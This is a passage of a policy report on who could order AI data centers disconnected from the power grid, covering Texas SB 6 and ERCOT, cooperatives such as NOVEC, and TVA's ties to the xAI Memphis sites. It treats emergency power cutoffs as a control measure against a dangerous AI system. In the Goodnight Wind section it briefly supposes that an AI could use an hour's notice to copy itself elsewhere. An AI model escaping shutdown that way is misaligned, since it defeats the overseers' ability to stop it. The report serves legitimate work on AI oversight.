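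| Paid reductions | Volunteers of at least 75 MW | Before an expected emergency, with 24 hours' notice | The customer cuts its demand under contract |
| Co-location conditions | New loads above 75 MW that share an existing power plant's connection | During the events each PUCT approval sets out | The customer cuts its demand or disconnects |

The PUCT can lower the 75-megawatt threshold for new connections if it finds that necessary. The backup provision works in steps:

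1. The customer tells its utility about its backup generators, and the utility passes the information to ERCOT.
2. ERCOT sets a point, before or during an energy emergency, at which it may warn customers that an instruction could follow.
3. ERCOT uses up the market services available to it, apart from those that steady the grid's frequency. They include customers already under contract to cut their demand, whom ERCOT can call on when reserves fall below 3,000 megawatts, according to ERCOT's *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026).
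4. ERCOT may then direct the utility, and the utility requires the customer to run its generators or curtail.

A data center with enough diesel could comply with such an instruction and keep computing, so this provision is almost useless for forcing a halt.

The equipment provision is closer to what a halt would need. Before a new customer connects at transmission voltage, its utility must have a protocol for curtailing it during firm load shedding, which means cutting off customers who have not agreed to be interruptible. The utility must also install whatever equipment that takes. The press called this a "kill switch". Under the statute, the utility develops the protocol and curtails the customer, while ERCOT makes sure that the protocol exists. Inside Climate News, however, described a grid operator that could disconnect data centers remotely. The utility must confer with the customer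 where feasible. The industry lobbied for 24 hours' notice before any disconnection, but the final law requires that notice only for the paid service.

The text of this provision sets no minimum size for the loads it covers, although Utility Dive reported a threshold of 75 megawatts. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* describes it as covering all non-critical customers who connect at transmission voltage after 2025, which the text supports. The provision exempts critical gas facilities and industrial sites where losing power would be dangerous.

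Senate Bill 6 binds cooperatives and city utilities in the provisions that matter most here, the equipment and co-location sections. Both sections name them, and the law adds the sections to the short list of market rules that apply to these utilities. The backup provision is less clear about cooperatives. It refers to an "electric utility or municipally owned utility", and Texas law usually treats cooperatives as a separate category. But another clause lets cooperatives add their own requirements, which implies that the connection standards cover their customers. Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* includes cooperatives among the utilities in its summary of the provision.

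The cut-off date leaves out a lot of existing computing. Gravois reported that by May 2025, ERCOT had approved 6,779 megawatts of large loads to start drawing power, more than 90 percent of it for data centers and cryptocurrency mining. Google's data center in Midlothian and Meta's in Fort Worth also predate the law. The most important case is the Stargate campus in Abilene, which Crusoe, a data center developer, is building for Oracle and OpenAI. Its first buildings were running in 2025, but DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that workers were still building other sections in August 2026. The campus could therefore have buildings on both sides of the date.

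Crusoe asked the PUCT to clarify what counts as a new large load. The PUCT's draft connection standards of March 2026 would have covered an existing site that added at least 75 megawatts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026). That definition applied to the connection process, so it doesn't settle whether an older campus that expands must install disconnection equipment. A utility can still open the breakers at an older site, but it may not have a protocol for doing so.

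### Where the rules stand

The PUCT has written the law's requirements into several rules. Its co-location rule requires a data center that shares a power plant's connection to be able to stop drawing power within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation.

In July 2026, the commissioners voted 5–0 for rules that require large computing sites to stay connected through brief grid disturbances. The rules apply to sites that ERCOT cleared to start drawing power on or after November 15, 2025. Webb reports that ERCOT could order a data center to disconnect if it trips offline during a disturbance.

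On September 18, the PUCT adopted the connection standards. DiGangi reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee, which Greenberg Traurig puts at $50,000 per megawatt in the draft, and gave developers more time to start using their power. By then Abbott had paused new connections. On August 3, he told the PUCT and ERCOT to audit every data center waiting to connect. In *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, Walton (2026) reported the pause and the December target for finishing the audit.

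### The Goodnight Wind decision

The best evidence of how the PUCT will use Senate Bill 6 comes from Goodnight Wind, a 265.5-megawatt wind farm in Armstrong County, in the Panhandle. Crusoe planned two AI data centers there that would share the wind farm's grid connection. The PUCT approved the first in April 2026, and the commissioners indicated that it could lose service in an emergency with an hour's notice or less, according to *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm* (Webb, 2026).

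The second, which Crusoe was developing with Google, would use 260 megawatts. The developers argued that a curtailment requirement for both sites, about 525 megawatts in all, would count the wind farm's output twice. They said the law only let the PUCT make up for the generation that the grid would lose. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) reports ERCOT's reply that a company could pair an enormous data center with a tiny power plant and leave most of its demand beyond ERCOT's control.

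The PUCT sided with ERCOT in July. If only one data center stopped, the other would use the wind farm's output and the grid would gain nothing. The order requires the second data center to disconnect fully from the ERCOT system when ERCOT instructs it to during a transmission emergency. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". Utility Dive reports that the site must be able to cut its full load within 30 minutes, by physically opening a breaker if necessary. Crusoe warned that shutting down within 30 minutes could damage servers and lose data. The commissioners treated that as a commercial risk the developer had accepted in exchange for a faster connection.

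The decision's conditions attach to the physical site and bind any future owner, which matters because a company called Ensign replaced Crusoe as the customer during the case. The PUCT also excluded the site from the calculation of two cooperatives' load-shedding obligations. The data center has its own obligation to disconnect, and its demand doesn't add to the cuts the cooperatives must make elsewhere.

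This is probably the clearest US precedent for ordering one named AI data center to disconnect completely, but it applies to a customer that accepted conditions to get a particular kind of connection. The order also only takes the data center off the grid. The wider site includes 933 megawatts of gas turbines under construction that will not connect to the grid, though the second data center's approved arrangement involves only the wind farm. Chris Talley, who co-founded a company called GridTracker, told Utility Dive that sharing a power plant's connection now essentially requires full backup, meaning enough to carry the load off-grid for a meaningful time. If he is right, a rule that makes data centers easier to disconnect also gives their owners a reason to install backup power that could keep them running afterward. The hour of notice that lets an operator save work would also give an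 AI system time to copy itself elsewhere, if it were able to.

### What Texas would need before using these powers on an AI system

ERCOT can cut customers off only when there is trouble with the grid. Under the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Load Shedding, Curtailments, and Redispatch* (2024), ERCOT directs "non-discriminatory" load shedding in response to "emergencies on the transmission system". An order to cut off three data centers because of the models they were running, on a day with no grid emergency, would meet neither condition. ERCOT could act if an AI system attacked the grid, or if a data center's power use became dangerously unstable.

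Companies already dispute how far ERCOT's authority extends. When ERCOT proposed rules on staying connected during grid disturbances, data centers and other large users argued that it could not regulate retail customers at all. Floyd Walker, a PUCT analyst, answered that rules for equipment don't regulate the customer, just as wiring codes don't regulate homeowners. That argument works for voltage settings, but it would be very hard to extend to the contents of an AI model.

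ERCOT would also object to a sudden halt on technical grounds. Ricardo de Azevedo, of the backup-power company ON.energy, told Webb that losing 2.6 gigawatts of demand at once in West Texas could take down the whole region's grid. He sells equipment that addresses the problem, but ERCOT raised a similar worry about instability in its own impact statement. Dispatchers would want to shut down several large campuses in stages.

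The governor could try to supply the missing authority by declaring a disaster, since the Texas Disaster Act counts a "cybersecurity event" among the causes of one. A declaration lets the governor issue orders with the force of law, suspend state rules that would get in the way, and commandeer private property in return for compensation. It lasts 30 days unless the governor renews it. The PUCT might instead use the Texas Utilities Code, which lets it issue a cease-and-desist order, without a hearing if necessary, against conduct that puts the public in immediate danger. That power covers only people and companies subject to the state's electricity laws, and a data center's lawyers would argue that those laws don't regulate running a model.

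Abbott's audit suggests that ERCOT would respond quickly to a governor. On the day of his letter, ERCOT announced that it would postpone the next stage of its study of large projects, due to begin four days later. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reports that Abbott warned projects they could lose access to the grid if they didn't disclose their owners and finances. White & Case note that the letter changed no law or policy. The letter also concerned data centers still waiting for power, which have much less to lose, and less to sue over, than those already running.

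A new statute would be a much firmer basis for ordering a cutoff. The Texas Legislature could let a named official trigger the disconnection protocols by certifying an AI emergency, and protect the utilities that complied. The statute would also have to extend the protocols to data centers that connected before 2026 and cover behind-the-meter generators. The next regular session begins in January 2027, and the governor can call a special session sooner. Without such a law, ERCOT's dispatchers could reach every utility on their grid within minutes but would have no clear authority to tell those utilities which AI data center to cut off.

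## Who can give orders to cooperatives and city-owned utilities?

Texas law makes cooperatives and city utilities follow ERCOT's instructions. FERC has no comparable power over them nationally, because section 201(f) of the Federal Power Act exempts most of them from the commission's authority. A federal official planning to cut power to data centers at several sites would have to find out who else can instruct each utility.

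### What the federal exemption covers

The U.S. Code's *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter* contains the exemption. The act's rules for electric utilities do not apply to the following unless a rule "makes specific reference thereto":

- the United States, the states, and their political subdivisions, such as cities and public utility districts
- a cooperative that receives loans under the Rural Electrification Act of 1936, or that sells less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year
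- any agency or corporation that these bodies wholly own
- their officers and employees, when they are doing their jobs

A cooperative has to meet only one of the two conditions to be exempt. A customer that draws 457 megawatts all year uses 4 million megawatt-hours, so a single large AI campus could push a small cooperative over the sales limit, and its exemption would then depend on federal loans. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative (NOVEC) is almost certainly over the limit already. NOVEC (2025) reported more than 60 data centers with a load of about 1,300 megawatts, and even at half that load on average, they would use 5.7 million megawatt-hours a year. NOVEC's *Document Center* includes an operating report for the Rural Utilities Service, the federal agency that makes the loans, which suggests but doesn't prove that NOVEC still borrows from it.

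Losing the exemption would do little to help FERC cut power to data centers. FERC would gain authority over the cooperative's wholesale sales and interstate transmission, but not over its retail sales, which include sales to data centers. Tri-State, a power supplier in the Mountain West then wholly owned by cooperatives, deliberately gave up its exemption by admitting a member that wasn't exempt. FERC confirmed in 2020 that it could regulate Tri-State, which gave it authority over Tri-State's rates but not over its members' customers.

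Section 201(b)(2) lists fifteen provisions that apply even to exempt utilities. Several deal with mergers, market manipulation and new transmission lines. FERC's connection orders are also on the list, but they add supply rather than remove it. Two provisions, both meant to protect the grid, could lead to an order to disconnect customers quickly. One makes NERC's reliability standards binding, so a cooperative has to obey its reliability coordinator. The other, which Congress added in 2015, lets the energy secretary issue orders in a grid security emergency. The emergency power in section 202(c) isn't on the list, although DOE has addressed orders under it to a city utility and a cooperative.

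### Who governs them instead

Some cities run their utility as a department under the city council, and others give it a separate board. Voters elect the boards of many public utility districts. A cooperative's members, who are its customers, elect its directors, and each member has one vote regardless of how much electricity it uses.

Few cooperative members vote in board elections. *Electric Cooperatives*, by Loeb (2026), an analyst at the Center for Progressive Reform, cites a finding that turnout is below 10 percent at more than 70 percent of cooperatives. The average cooperative has about 24,500 customers, according to the Energy Information Administration, so fewer than 2,500 people may have chosen the directors who would decide whether to cut off a data center.

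People in the industry often call cooperatives self-regulated, and Loeb agrees that states mostly leave them alone, but states could regulate them more. In *Arkansas Electric Cooperative Corp. v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983), a power supplier argued that it needed no state regulation because its board represented its 17 customers, but the Supreme Court let the state regulate the supplier's rates. In the 1990s, two federal appeals courts held that the federal agency lending to cooperatives couldn't override state commissions that had refused to let cooperatives raise their rates.

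As of 2020, seven state commissions fully regulated cooperatives' rates: those of Arizona, Hawaii, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Maryland and Vermont. By another count from that year, 14 states had authority over the rates of distribution cooperatives, which deliver power to homes and businesses. The counts probably differ because many states regulate cooperatives only in part. According to the Oklahoma Corporation Commission's *Electric Utility* page, most of the state's cooperatives have opted out of price regulation, though the commission still regulates service reliability for some. The Arkansas Public Service Commission includes 17 distribution cooperatives among the utilities it regulates. In Wyoming, as of 2021, a cooperative's board could vote to leave rate regulation only if the cooperative sold less than 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which a 230-megawatt data center would use by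 itself.

State commissions have less power over city utilities. The American Public Power Association's *Authority of State Commissions to Regulate Rates of Public Power Utilities* (2014) lists Indiana, Maine, Maryland, Rhode Island and Vermont among the states that fully regulated city utilities' rates. An Indiana city could opt out by ordinance or a public vote. Arkansas's commission doesn't regulate city utilities at all, and Oklahoma law bars the state's commission from regulating any government-run electric utility.

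Most of these counts concern rates, but powers over service and emergencies matter more here, because a commission that can set a cooperative's prices can't necessarily order it to cut off a customer. Virginia lets a cooperative raise its rates by up to 5 percent over three years without the commission's approval, but the Code of Virginia's *Regulation by Commission* gives the commission the same jurisdiction over a cooperative's regulated services as over any other company's. The commission could therefore authorize NOVEC to curtail customers on the same terms as Dominion, and only during a shortage. A governor's emergency orders also generally apply to utilities regardless of who owns them. In Northern Virginia, a state official would therefore have much the same powers over NOVEC as over Dominion.

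### Six utilities with large data centers

NOVEC has about 184,000 customers, and data centers used 69 percent of its electricity in the year to July 2025. According to its *Future Ready* page, its data center accounts grew from 14 in 2015 to nearly 100 in 2026. The cooperative's 2024–2025 annual report counted 59 data center buildings on 30 campuses, with about 2,500 megawatts of contracted capacity, nearly twice what the data centers were drawing (NOVEC 2025). An order that named only a company or a campus could leave NOVEC's staff unsure which of several accounts it meant.

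Its neighbor, the Rappahannock Electric Cooperative, is planning for even more. Its *2025 Large Load Adjustment* (2025) lists 35 data center sites, up from 18 a year earlier. Customers had signed construction agreements for 4.5 gigawatts and earlier-stage engineering letters for nearly 14 gigawatts more. Some of these projects may never be built.

Rappahannock Electric Cooperative also separates the sale of power from its delivery. Since 2025, the Code of Virginia's *Utility Consumer Services Cooperatives and Utility Aggregation Cooperatives* has let a cooperative's subsidiary make unregulated power sales to members whose demand is expected to exceed 90 megawatts. Rappahannock set up an affiliate, Hyperscale Energy Services, to buy power for its large data centers, while the cooperative builds and runs the lines. An order to the affiliate would interfere with a data center's power purchases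 but wouldn't disconnect it. An order to cut power would have to go to the cooperative, whose delivery service the commission still regulates.

The other four utilities in the table are spread across four states. None has a state commission that sets its ordinary retail rates.

| Utility | Data centers | Who governs it | State oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOVEC, Virginia | About 1,300 MW at more than 60 sites | Seven directors elected by members | Commission regulates rates and service |
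| Rappahannock Electric Cooperative, Virginia | 35 sites, mostly future demand | Directors elected by members | Commission regulates delivery |
| Umatilla Electric Cooperative, Oregon | Amazon campuses | Directors elected by members | Commission regulates safety |
| Silicon Valley Power, California | More than half of the city's electricity use | Santa Clara's elected city council | Commission doesn't set rates |
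| Omaha Public Power District, Nebraska | Google and Meta campuses | Eight directors elected by voters | A state board approves plants and lines |
| CPS Energy, Texas | Microsoft campuses and others | Five trustees, including San Antonio's mayor | City council approves rates; ERCOT directs load shedding |

Anyone who wanted to stop computing at one site served by each of these utilities would deal with six governing bodies in five states. The two in Virginia answer to the same commission.

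### Control through a power supplier

Many small utilities depend on a larger one for power, and the supplier can force them to cut their load. Loeb estimates that 65 to 70 percent of cooperatives' energy comes through "all-requirements" contracts, under which a cooperative buys nearly all its power from one supplier for decades. Rappahannock buys wholesale power through Old Dominion Electric Cooperative. Some city utilities and cooperatives depend on federal suppliers. Memphis's city utility depends on TVA, and the Umatilla cooperative depends partly on Bonneville.

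Under the emergency plan of North Plains Electric Cooperative in the Texas Panhandle, the cooperative's required share of any emergency cut goes each January into the control system of its supplier, Golden Spread Electric Cooperative. When a request to shed load comes, North Plains opens circuits at its substations and rotates the outage among its members, usually by the hour. It tries to spare critical customers but doesn't guarantee them power.

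Like a reliability coordinator, the supplier sets how much power North Plains must cut but not which customers lose it. The supplier could ask the cooperative to cut a particular circuit, but the load-shedding plan wouldn't oblige it to agree. Ending the contract would take far too long for the threat to work. Kit Carson, Delta-Montrose, United Power and La Plata, four cooperatives in New Mexico and Colorado, each paid millions of dollars to leave their supplier, Tri-State, and such exits take years to negotiate.

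If a data center has its own substation, the company that owns the transmission lines can cut off its power more precisely. Dominion's high-voltage lines feed NOVEC's substations, so Dominion could cut off some NOVEC data centers by opening breakers on its own network. It would need a legal reason, because it owes NOVEC transmission service under a tariff that FERC regulates. PJM could provide one only if the grid were in trouble.

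### How quickly could NOVEC disconnect its largest data center?

Suppose a federal official asks NOVEC to cut off its largest data center, and neither the governor nor any other authority with jurisdiction has issued an order. The official would first call the president, who is also the chief executive. The cooperative's bylaws don't require a board vote to disconnect a customer (NOVEC, 2024). The president has the general duties of the office, so the disconnection would depend on whether the cooperative's own rules allow it.

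NOVEC's *Terms and Conditions for Providing Electric Service* (2024) lets the cooperative end service without notice when "authorities having jurisdiction" order it, or in "other cases of emergency", a phrase that follows a reference to supply shortages. A separate clause lets NOVEC switch off part of its network, without liability, during a riot, war, fire or "any other cause where the Cooperative believes it is necessary" to protect the public.

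That is broader than Dominion's version, which covers only dangers near its live equipment. NOVEC's president could plausibly rely on it to cut power to a data center running a dangerous AI system. The data center's lawyers would reply that the general words cover only events like those listed, and would cite Virginia's ten-day notice rule. NOVEC could answer that it had only interrupted the service, but that argument would weaken the longer the site went without power.

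A cautious cooperative president would want the board's support before cutting power to a data center. A cooperative has no outside shareholders to absorb a large damages award, so its members would pay it through their rates. The cutoff could also put a major source of the cooperative's revenue at risk.

The board has seven directors and meets once a month. In 2025, regular meetings were four or five weeks apart. The chairman, or a majority of the directors, can call a special meeting, but every director must get written notice at least five days ahead, which can go by email. The directors can shorten this:

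1. Any director can waive the notice in writing.
2. A director who attends has also waived it, unless he or she came only to object that the meeting was improper.
3. Four directors make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so three votes could be enough.

If all seven directors cooperated, they could meet the same day. If one couldn't be reached or refused to waive notice, the others could still vote, but the data center would have grounds to challenge the result. The chairman could avoid some of this difficulty by appointing an executive committee, which the bylaws allow to act for the board between meetings. The five-day notice rule applies to board meetings, so the committee could probably act at once, although the bylaws also require the full board to vote on any actions a committee proposes.

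NOVEC's members own the cooperative but could not decide in time to cut the data center's power. Calling a special meeting requires a request from two-thirds of the directors or a petition signed by 10 percent of members, followed by at least ten days' notice. Expelling the data center as a member would take the votes of five of the seven directors, who would first have to find that it had broken the cooperative's rules.

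Dominion and PJM have no veto over NOVEC's decision about a retail customer, but staff at both would want a warning first. The switching should be simple. NOVEC (2026) reports that it has charged data centers more than $1.7 billion for dedicated substations, so its staff could probably isolate the largest site without cutting off its neighbors.

Public bodies can often meet sooner. California's open-meetings law, which covers Santa Clara's council, normally requires 24 hours' notice of a special meeting but allows one hour in an emergency, and less in the gravest cases. Texas also allows one hour, and Nebraska lets a public board hold an emergency meeting without reasonable advance notice if the minutes say what the emergency was. On paper, Santa Clara's council could meet within an hour, while one uncooperative director could delay NOVEC's board for five days. If Virginia's governor ordered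 the disconnection, NOVEC's board would not need to meet, because the clause lets the cooperative's president disconnect the site on orders from authorities.

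## Could the federal government cut power through TVA and Bonneville?

TVA and Bonneville are the two largest power suppliers owned by the federal government, so a president who wanted a data center disconnected could approach either one as its owner, without needing regulatory power over it. TVA is a corporation with its own board. Bonneville is part of DOE, and its chief works for the energy secretary.

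### Who can instruct TVA

TVA supplies about 10 million people in seven states. Most of its power goes to 153 city utilities and cooperatives, which it calls local power companies. About sixty large industrial customers and federal sites buy from TVA directly. TVA's board sets wholesale rates and regulates the local companies' retail rates. TVA is also its region's balancing authority and reliability coordinator, so its managers could cut off a customer without persuading a separate grid operator such as PJM.

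The president appoints TVA's nine directors, with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms, and the directors hire the chief executive. No law lets the president order the board to act, but he can fire its members. A federal appeals court upheld Franklin Roosevelt's 1938 removal of the chairman. In spring 2025, President Trump fired three directors, which left the board without the five members it needs for a quorum. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2025) heard in October that TVA couldn't approve large new loads until it had a quorum again.

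Four new directors joined TVA's board in January 2026 (T&D World, *TVA Appoints Four New Members to its Board of Directors*). One of them, Mitch Graves, is a healthcare executive who was on the board of the Memphis utility that supplies xAI (S&P Global, 2025). He has since become TVA's chair, and the American Public Power Association quotes him as calling TVA "fully aligned with the Trump administration's energy dominance policy."

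TVA has also changed chief executives. According to Beecher Local's *TVA reports solid financial results, acknowledges resource plan delays* (2026), Tennessee's two senators wanted an "interim CEO trusted by the president", but the board promoted Don Moul, TVA's chief operating officer, in April 2025. Moul, whose pay package was worth almost $6 million, announced his retirement right after Trump capped TVA salaries at $500,000. Mike Skaggs was interim chief executive by August 2026.

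A president can therefore get TVA to comply over months, but to cut power within an hour he would need the chief executive to agree. The chief executive probably wouldn't need a board vote, because TVA ran its grid for about nine months without a quorum. Firing the directors during a crisis wouldn't help, since their replacements would need Senate confirmation. The TVA Act lets the government take over TVA's property for war purposes, but only in a war or a national emergency declared by Congress.

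### What TVA could do to one customer

The TVA Act lets the board sell power under contracts of up to twenty years and gives it wide discretion over their terms. It also makes sales to industry a secondary purpose, behind homes and farms. Neither provision entitles TVA to break a contract with a data center that has done nothing wrong, and the customer could sue. *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019) held that TVA is liable for its commercial activities much as a private company would be, but left room for immunity when it acts as a government. TVA would argue that stopping a dangerous AI system was a governmental act, while the data center would argue that failing to deliver electricity TVA had sold was a commercial one.

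TVA could avoid much of that argument by putting the right to disconnect in the contract. Its policy requires the board to approve any load above 100 megawatts, and the board can set conditions on its approval. TVA already does this for grid emergencies. In 2025, for example, Google agreed to reduce machine-learning work at a TVA-supplied data center when the grid is strained. A clause covering a certified AI emergency would be new, but the board could probably adopt one without an act of Congress. It would bind only customers who signed later or agreed to change their contracts.

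The board has been rewriting its terms for data centers anyway. On August 20, 2026, TVA (2026) announced a separate data center rate meant to keep households and factories from paying for the growth in data center demand. It had also signed a national pledge that large users would pay the full cost of their power. Data centers made up 18 percent of TVA's industrial load in 2025, according to Axios' *TVA pledges to tackle "electric rate fairness" as data center demand surges* (2026), and TVA expects their growth to double by 2030. In November 2026, DiGangi's *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (2026) reported another large contract.

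Many of these data centers are not TVA's own customers. Axios' *Data center demand gut-check* (2026) lists a Meta data center and two DC BLOX sites in Huntsville, Alabama, where the city utility delivers TVA's power. To cut one off, TVA would have to ask the city utility to do it or open its own breakers upstream, which might also black out a neighborhood.

### The xAI sites around Memphis

Colossus 2, on the southern edge of Memphis, was the world's largest operating AI data center in September 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that its computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts. It belongs to xAI, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI. The data center's electricity arrangements have changed twice in about two years, and each change has altered who could switch it off.

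The company began as a customer of Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW). In 2024 MLGW was preparing to supply the first Colossus with 150 megawatts, enough to require the TVA board's approval. The Memphis coalition (2024), a group of environmental and community organizations, objected that neither MLGW's board nor the city council had approved the load. In *Correspondence to TVA* (2024), MLGW's general counsel replied that the utility's studies had covered the effect on the local grid, and that it had made no request to TVA's board on xAI's behalf. The Memphis Flyer nevertheless described the TVA board's vote that November as approving MLGW's request.

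Jeff Lyash, TVA's chief executive at the time, said TVA could not have refused xAI: "We have an obligation to serve, so our answer will always be yes" (Louisville Public Media, *TVA approves power agreement for Elon Musk's supercomputer*, 2024). TVA could, however, decide when to supply the power and on what conditions, and one condition was that xAI reduce its demand at peak times. Before the vote, Hardiman's *TVA board to vote on powering xAI* cited an unnamed person who said the company planned to cut its load to zero if TVA's grid was under stress. If the final terms included this, TVA gained a contractual way to take an AI data center off the grid entirely, but only during such stress.

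In August 2026 the board approved a different item, which its press release lists only as "Load Greater than 100 megawatts". The customer was not xAI or SpaceX but MZX Tech LLC, an affiliate of SpaceXAI that owns the Colossus 2 land, according to Memphis *Commercial Appeal* reporting summarized in Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). MZX Tech will buy directly from TVA at the new rate, which is about 10 percent higher for data centers above 5 megawatts. Techstrong.it reports that the request was for 100 megawatts to serve buildings named Macrohard and Minihard, so Colossus 2 may not be the only site on the new account.

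A federal cutoff is much simpler when SpaceXAI buys directly from TVA. While the city utility, MLGW, delivered all the grid power, TVA had to go through MLGW's dispatchers to interrupt it. TVA's control room should be able to interrupt a direct connection, since the line has to join TVA's network at a TVA substation. SpaceXAI is building the new lines and transformers, but that shouldn't prevent the agency from opening the breakers at TVA's end.

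It is hard to say how much grid power would stop. MLGW was supplying less than 160 megawatts to the company's two Memphis campuses together, and TVA has approved somewhat more than 100. If both amounts went entirely to Colossus 2, they would cover a little over a quarter of the 946 megawatts, but the first Colossus uses much of that power. On November 29, Elon Musk wrote on X that a 500-kilovolt link to TVA would bring Colossus 2 "almost a gigawatt of additional power". The next day, The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported that the company and TVA were officially linked, but TVA had given no figure close to Musk's.

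For now, most of the electricity comes from gas turbines. The largest group is in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, where Voltgrid News reports that the state upheld a permit for 41 turbines totaling 1.2 gigawatts. Gaffney wrote in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* in September 2026 that dozens of temporary turbines were powering the expansion. The company also has batteries, and Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Tesla Megapacks in a July satellite image. If each holds 3.9 megawatt-hours, as recent models typically do, they could run Colossus 2's computers for about three hours.

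A TVA cutoff would therefore leave the Southaven turbines running, and TVA has no authority over them. Mississippi's regulators or the gas supplier might be able to shut them down. If Musk's gigawatt arrives and the company retires its temporary turbines, TVA could control most of the site's power, but very little would change if the company kept them as a reserve.

A cutoff could also affect other developers that rent computing from SpaceX. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI company Reflection AI will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029.

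### What happened when TVA ordered cuts in December 2022

Just before Christmas 2022, TVA ordered all its local power companies to use less electricity, the first time it had ever done so. Winter Storm Elliott had frozen equipment at TVA's power plants while the cold drove demand to record levels.

The order followed a program with six numbered steps, which Chinthavali and Tansakul (2024), in *Winter Storm Elliott*, describe in a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The first three steps cover savings in the utilities' own offices, public appeals and slightly lower voltage. The others disconnect customers or require them to cut back:

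- **Step 40:** Local companies tell industrial customers with contracts of 5 megawatts or more to cut back within 30 minutes to what they need for safety and fire protection. They then check that each one has done so.
- **Step 50:** Local companies open breakers on neighborhood circuits in rotation, for 30 to 90 minutes each.
- **Step 60:** Local companies open specified breakers at once to keep the voltage from collapsing.

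Step 40 of TVA's procedures comes closest to a halt, requiring the largest customers to stop nearly everything within half an hour. Data centers would probably be among them, because TVA includes data centers in its industrial load. Taken literally, the step leaves no power for servers. However, it relies on each customer to shut itself down, covers all the large customers at once, and applies only in a grid emergency.

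TVA's *Winter Storm Elliott After-Action Report* (2023) gives the times, in Central time:

| | December 23 | December 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Order to 153 local companies | 5 percent at 9:31 a.m. | 5 percent at 4:51 a.m., raised to 10 percent at 5:12 a.m. |
| End of the order | 11:43 a.m. | 10:30 a.m. |
| Total reduction in demand | About 2,900 MW | About 4,800 MW |

These totals are larger than 5 and 10 percent of demand, which was a little over 30,000 megawatts. They probably include about 1,600 megawatts from industrial customers whose contracts let TVA interrupt their power. TVA had called on those customers at 4:48 on the first morning. Lyash wrote in *Guest column by Jeff Lyash, CEO, Tennessee Valley Authority* that the industrial and directly served customers had cut their use in 30 minutes or less.

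TVA concluded that the local companies had responded quickly. Chinthavali and Tansakul found that the speed varied from city to city. Knoxville's utility took 35 to 40 minutes to act on the first order, because nobody there had carried one out before and staff had to consult senior managers during the holidays. On the second day it took four minutes. Nashville's utility had eight minutes' warning on the first day. Its staff were so busy with Step 40 that they forgot to confirm it, and the Step 50 order arrived as soon as they hung up from TVA's follow-up call.

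Memphis seems to have been slower to cut power. The Daily Memphian's *MLGW preps to restart rolling blackouts* (2022) says that MLGW announced blackouts at around 11 a.m. on December 23, about ninety minutes after TVA's order, and then said at a noon press conference that it wouldn't go ahead with them. The Daily Memphian's *Rolling blackouts lasting longer than expected* says instead that the first round began just before TVA withdrew the order. Either way, the utility that now serves the xAI campuses did little on the first morning, although MLGW (2022) tells its customers that it must carry out such orders immediately. It did shed load on the second day, when its remote controls opened breakers reliably, but about 30 percent of the breakers wouldn't close again in the cold, and crews had to drive to the substations.

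The local companies complied because each had signed a contract that required it, and because the alternative was a wider blackout. They also depend on TVA, since nearly all have agreed to generate no more than 5 percent of their own power, according to WPLN's *Lowering your thermostat really did help prevent blackouts during Tennessee's frigid week*. An order to disconnect a named data center on a mild day would not be backed by the contract or the threat of a blackout. The speed of the response is still encouraging, because Knoxville improved from about 40 minutes to four with a single day's practice. It has since hired an emergency coordinator, begun annual exercises and automated much of the switching.

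### Who can instruct Bonneville

Bonneville sells the output of 31 federal dams in the Columbia River basin and one nuclear plant, and it owns about three-quarters of the Northwest's high-voltage transmission lines. The energy secretary appoints its administrator and, under the 1977 law that created DOE, exercises Bonneville's powers "by and through" that administrator. An instruction could go from the president to the secretary to the administrator in an afternoon, with no board to consult. If the administrator refused, the secretary could appoint a replacement without Senate confirmation.

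However, the secretary can't order Bonneville to violate its statutes or contracts, and challenges to Bonneville's decisions go straight to a federal appeals court. Bonneville sells wholesale power to more than 130 public utilities and cooperatives under contracts that run to 2028, and successor contracts run to 2044. The Northwest Power Act of 1980 requires it to meet the needs of public utilities and cooperatives that ask, and bars it from selling directly to new industrial customers. No data center buys power directly from Bonneville, so it has no direct sales to data centers that it could stop.

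### New large single loads

Cheap federal hydropower is one reason data centers moved to Oregon and Washington, but the largest ones mostly don't get it at the cheap rate. When Congress passed the 1980 act, public utilities feared that big new factories would use up the dams' limited output and leave households to pay for costlier power. The act therefore created a category called a new large single load, which covers any new or expanded facility that adds at least 10 average megawatts to a utility's needs within twelve months. An average megawatt is one megawatt used continuously for a year, so the threshold is 87,600 megawatt-hours.

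A utility can ask Bonneville for power to serve such a load, but it has to pay a separate rate based on the cost of new supplies, which is usually well above the ordinary rate. Most utilities find it cheaper to buy elsewhere or let the data center company arrange its own supply. A site could stay under the threshold by growing 9 average megawatts a year, but it would then need decades to become a large AI campus.

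The power that the utility buys elsewhere still has to cross the region, and it usually does so on Bonneville's lines. The main data center clusters depend on Bonneville to different degrees:

| Location | Large data center companies | Local utility | What Bonneville provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umatilla and Morrow counties, Oregon | Amazon | Umatilla Electric Cooperative | Transmission, and power for the cooperative's other members |
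| The Dalles, Oregon | Google | Northern Wasco County public utility district | Transmission, and power for ordinary customers |
| Prineville, Oregon | Meta, Apple | PacifiCorp, an investor-owned utility | Transmission into the area |
| Quincy, Washington | Microsoft and others | Grant County public utility district, which owns two dams | Connections to the wider grid |
| Hillsboro, Oregon | Many cloud companies and landlords | Portland General Electric, an investor-owned utility | Part of the surrounding transmission network |

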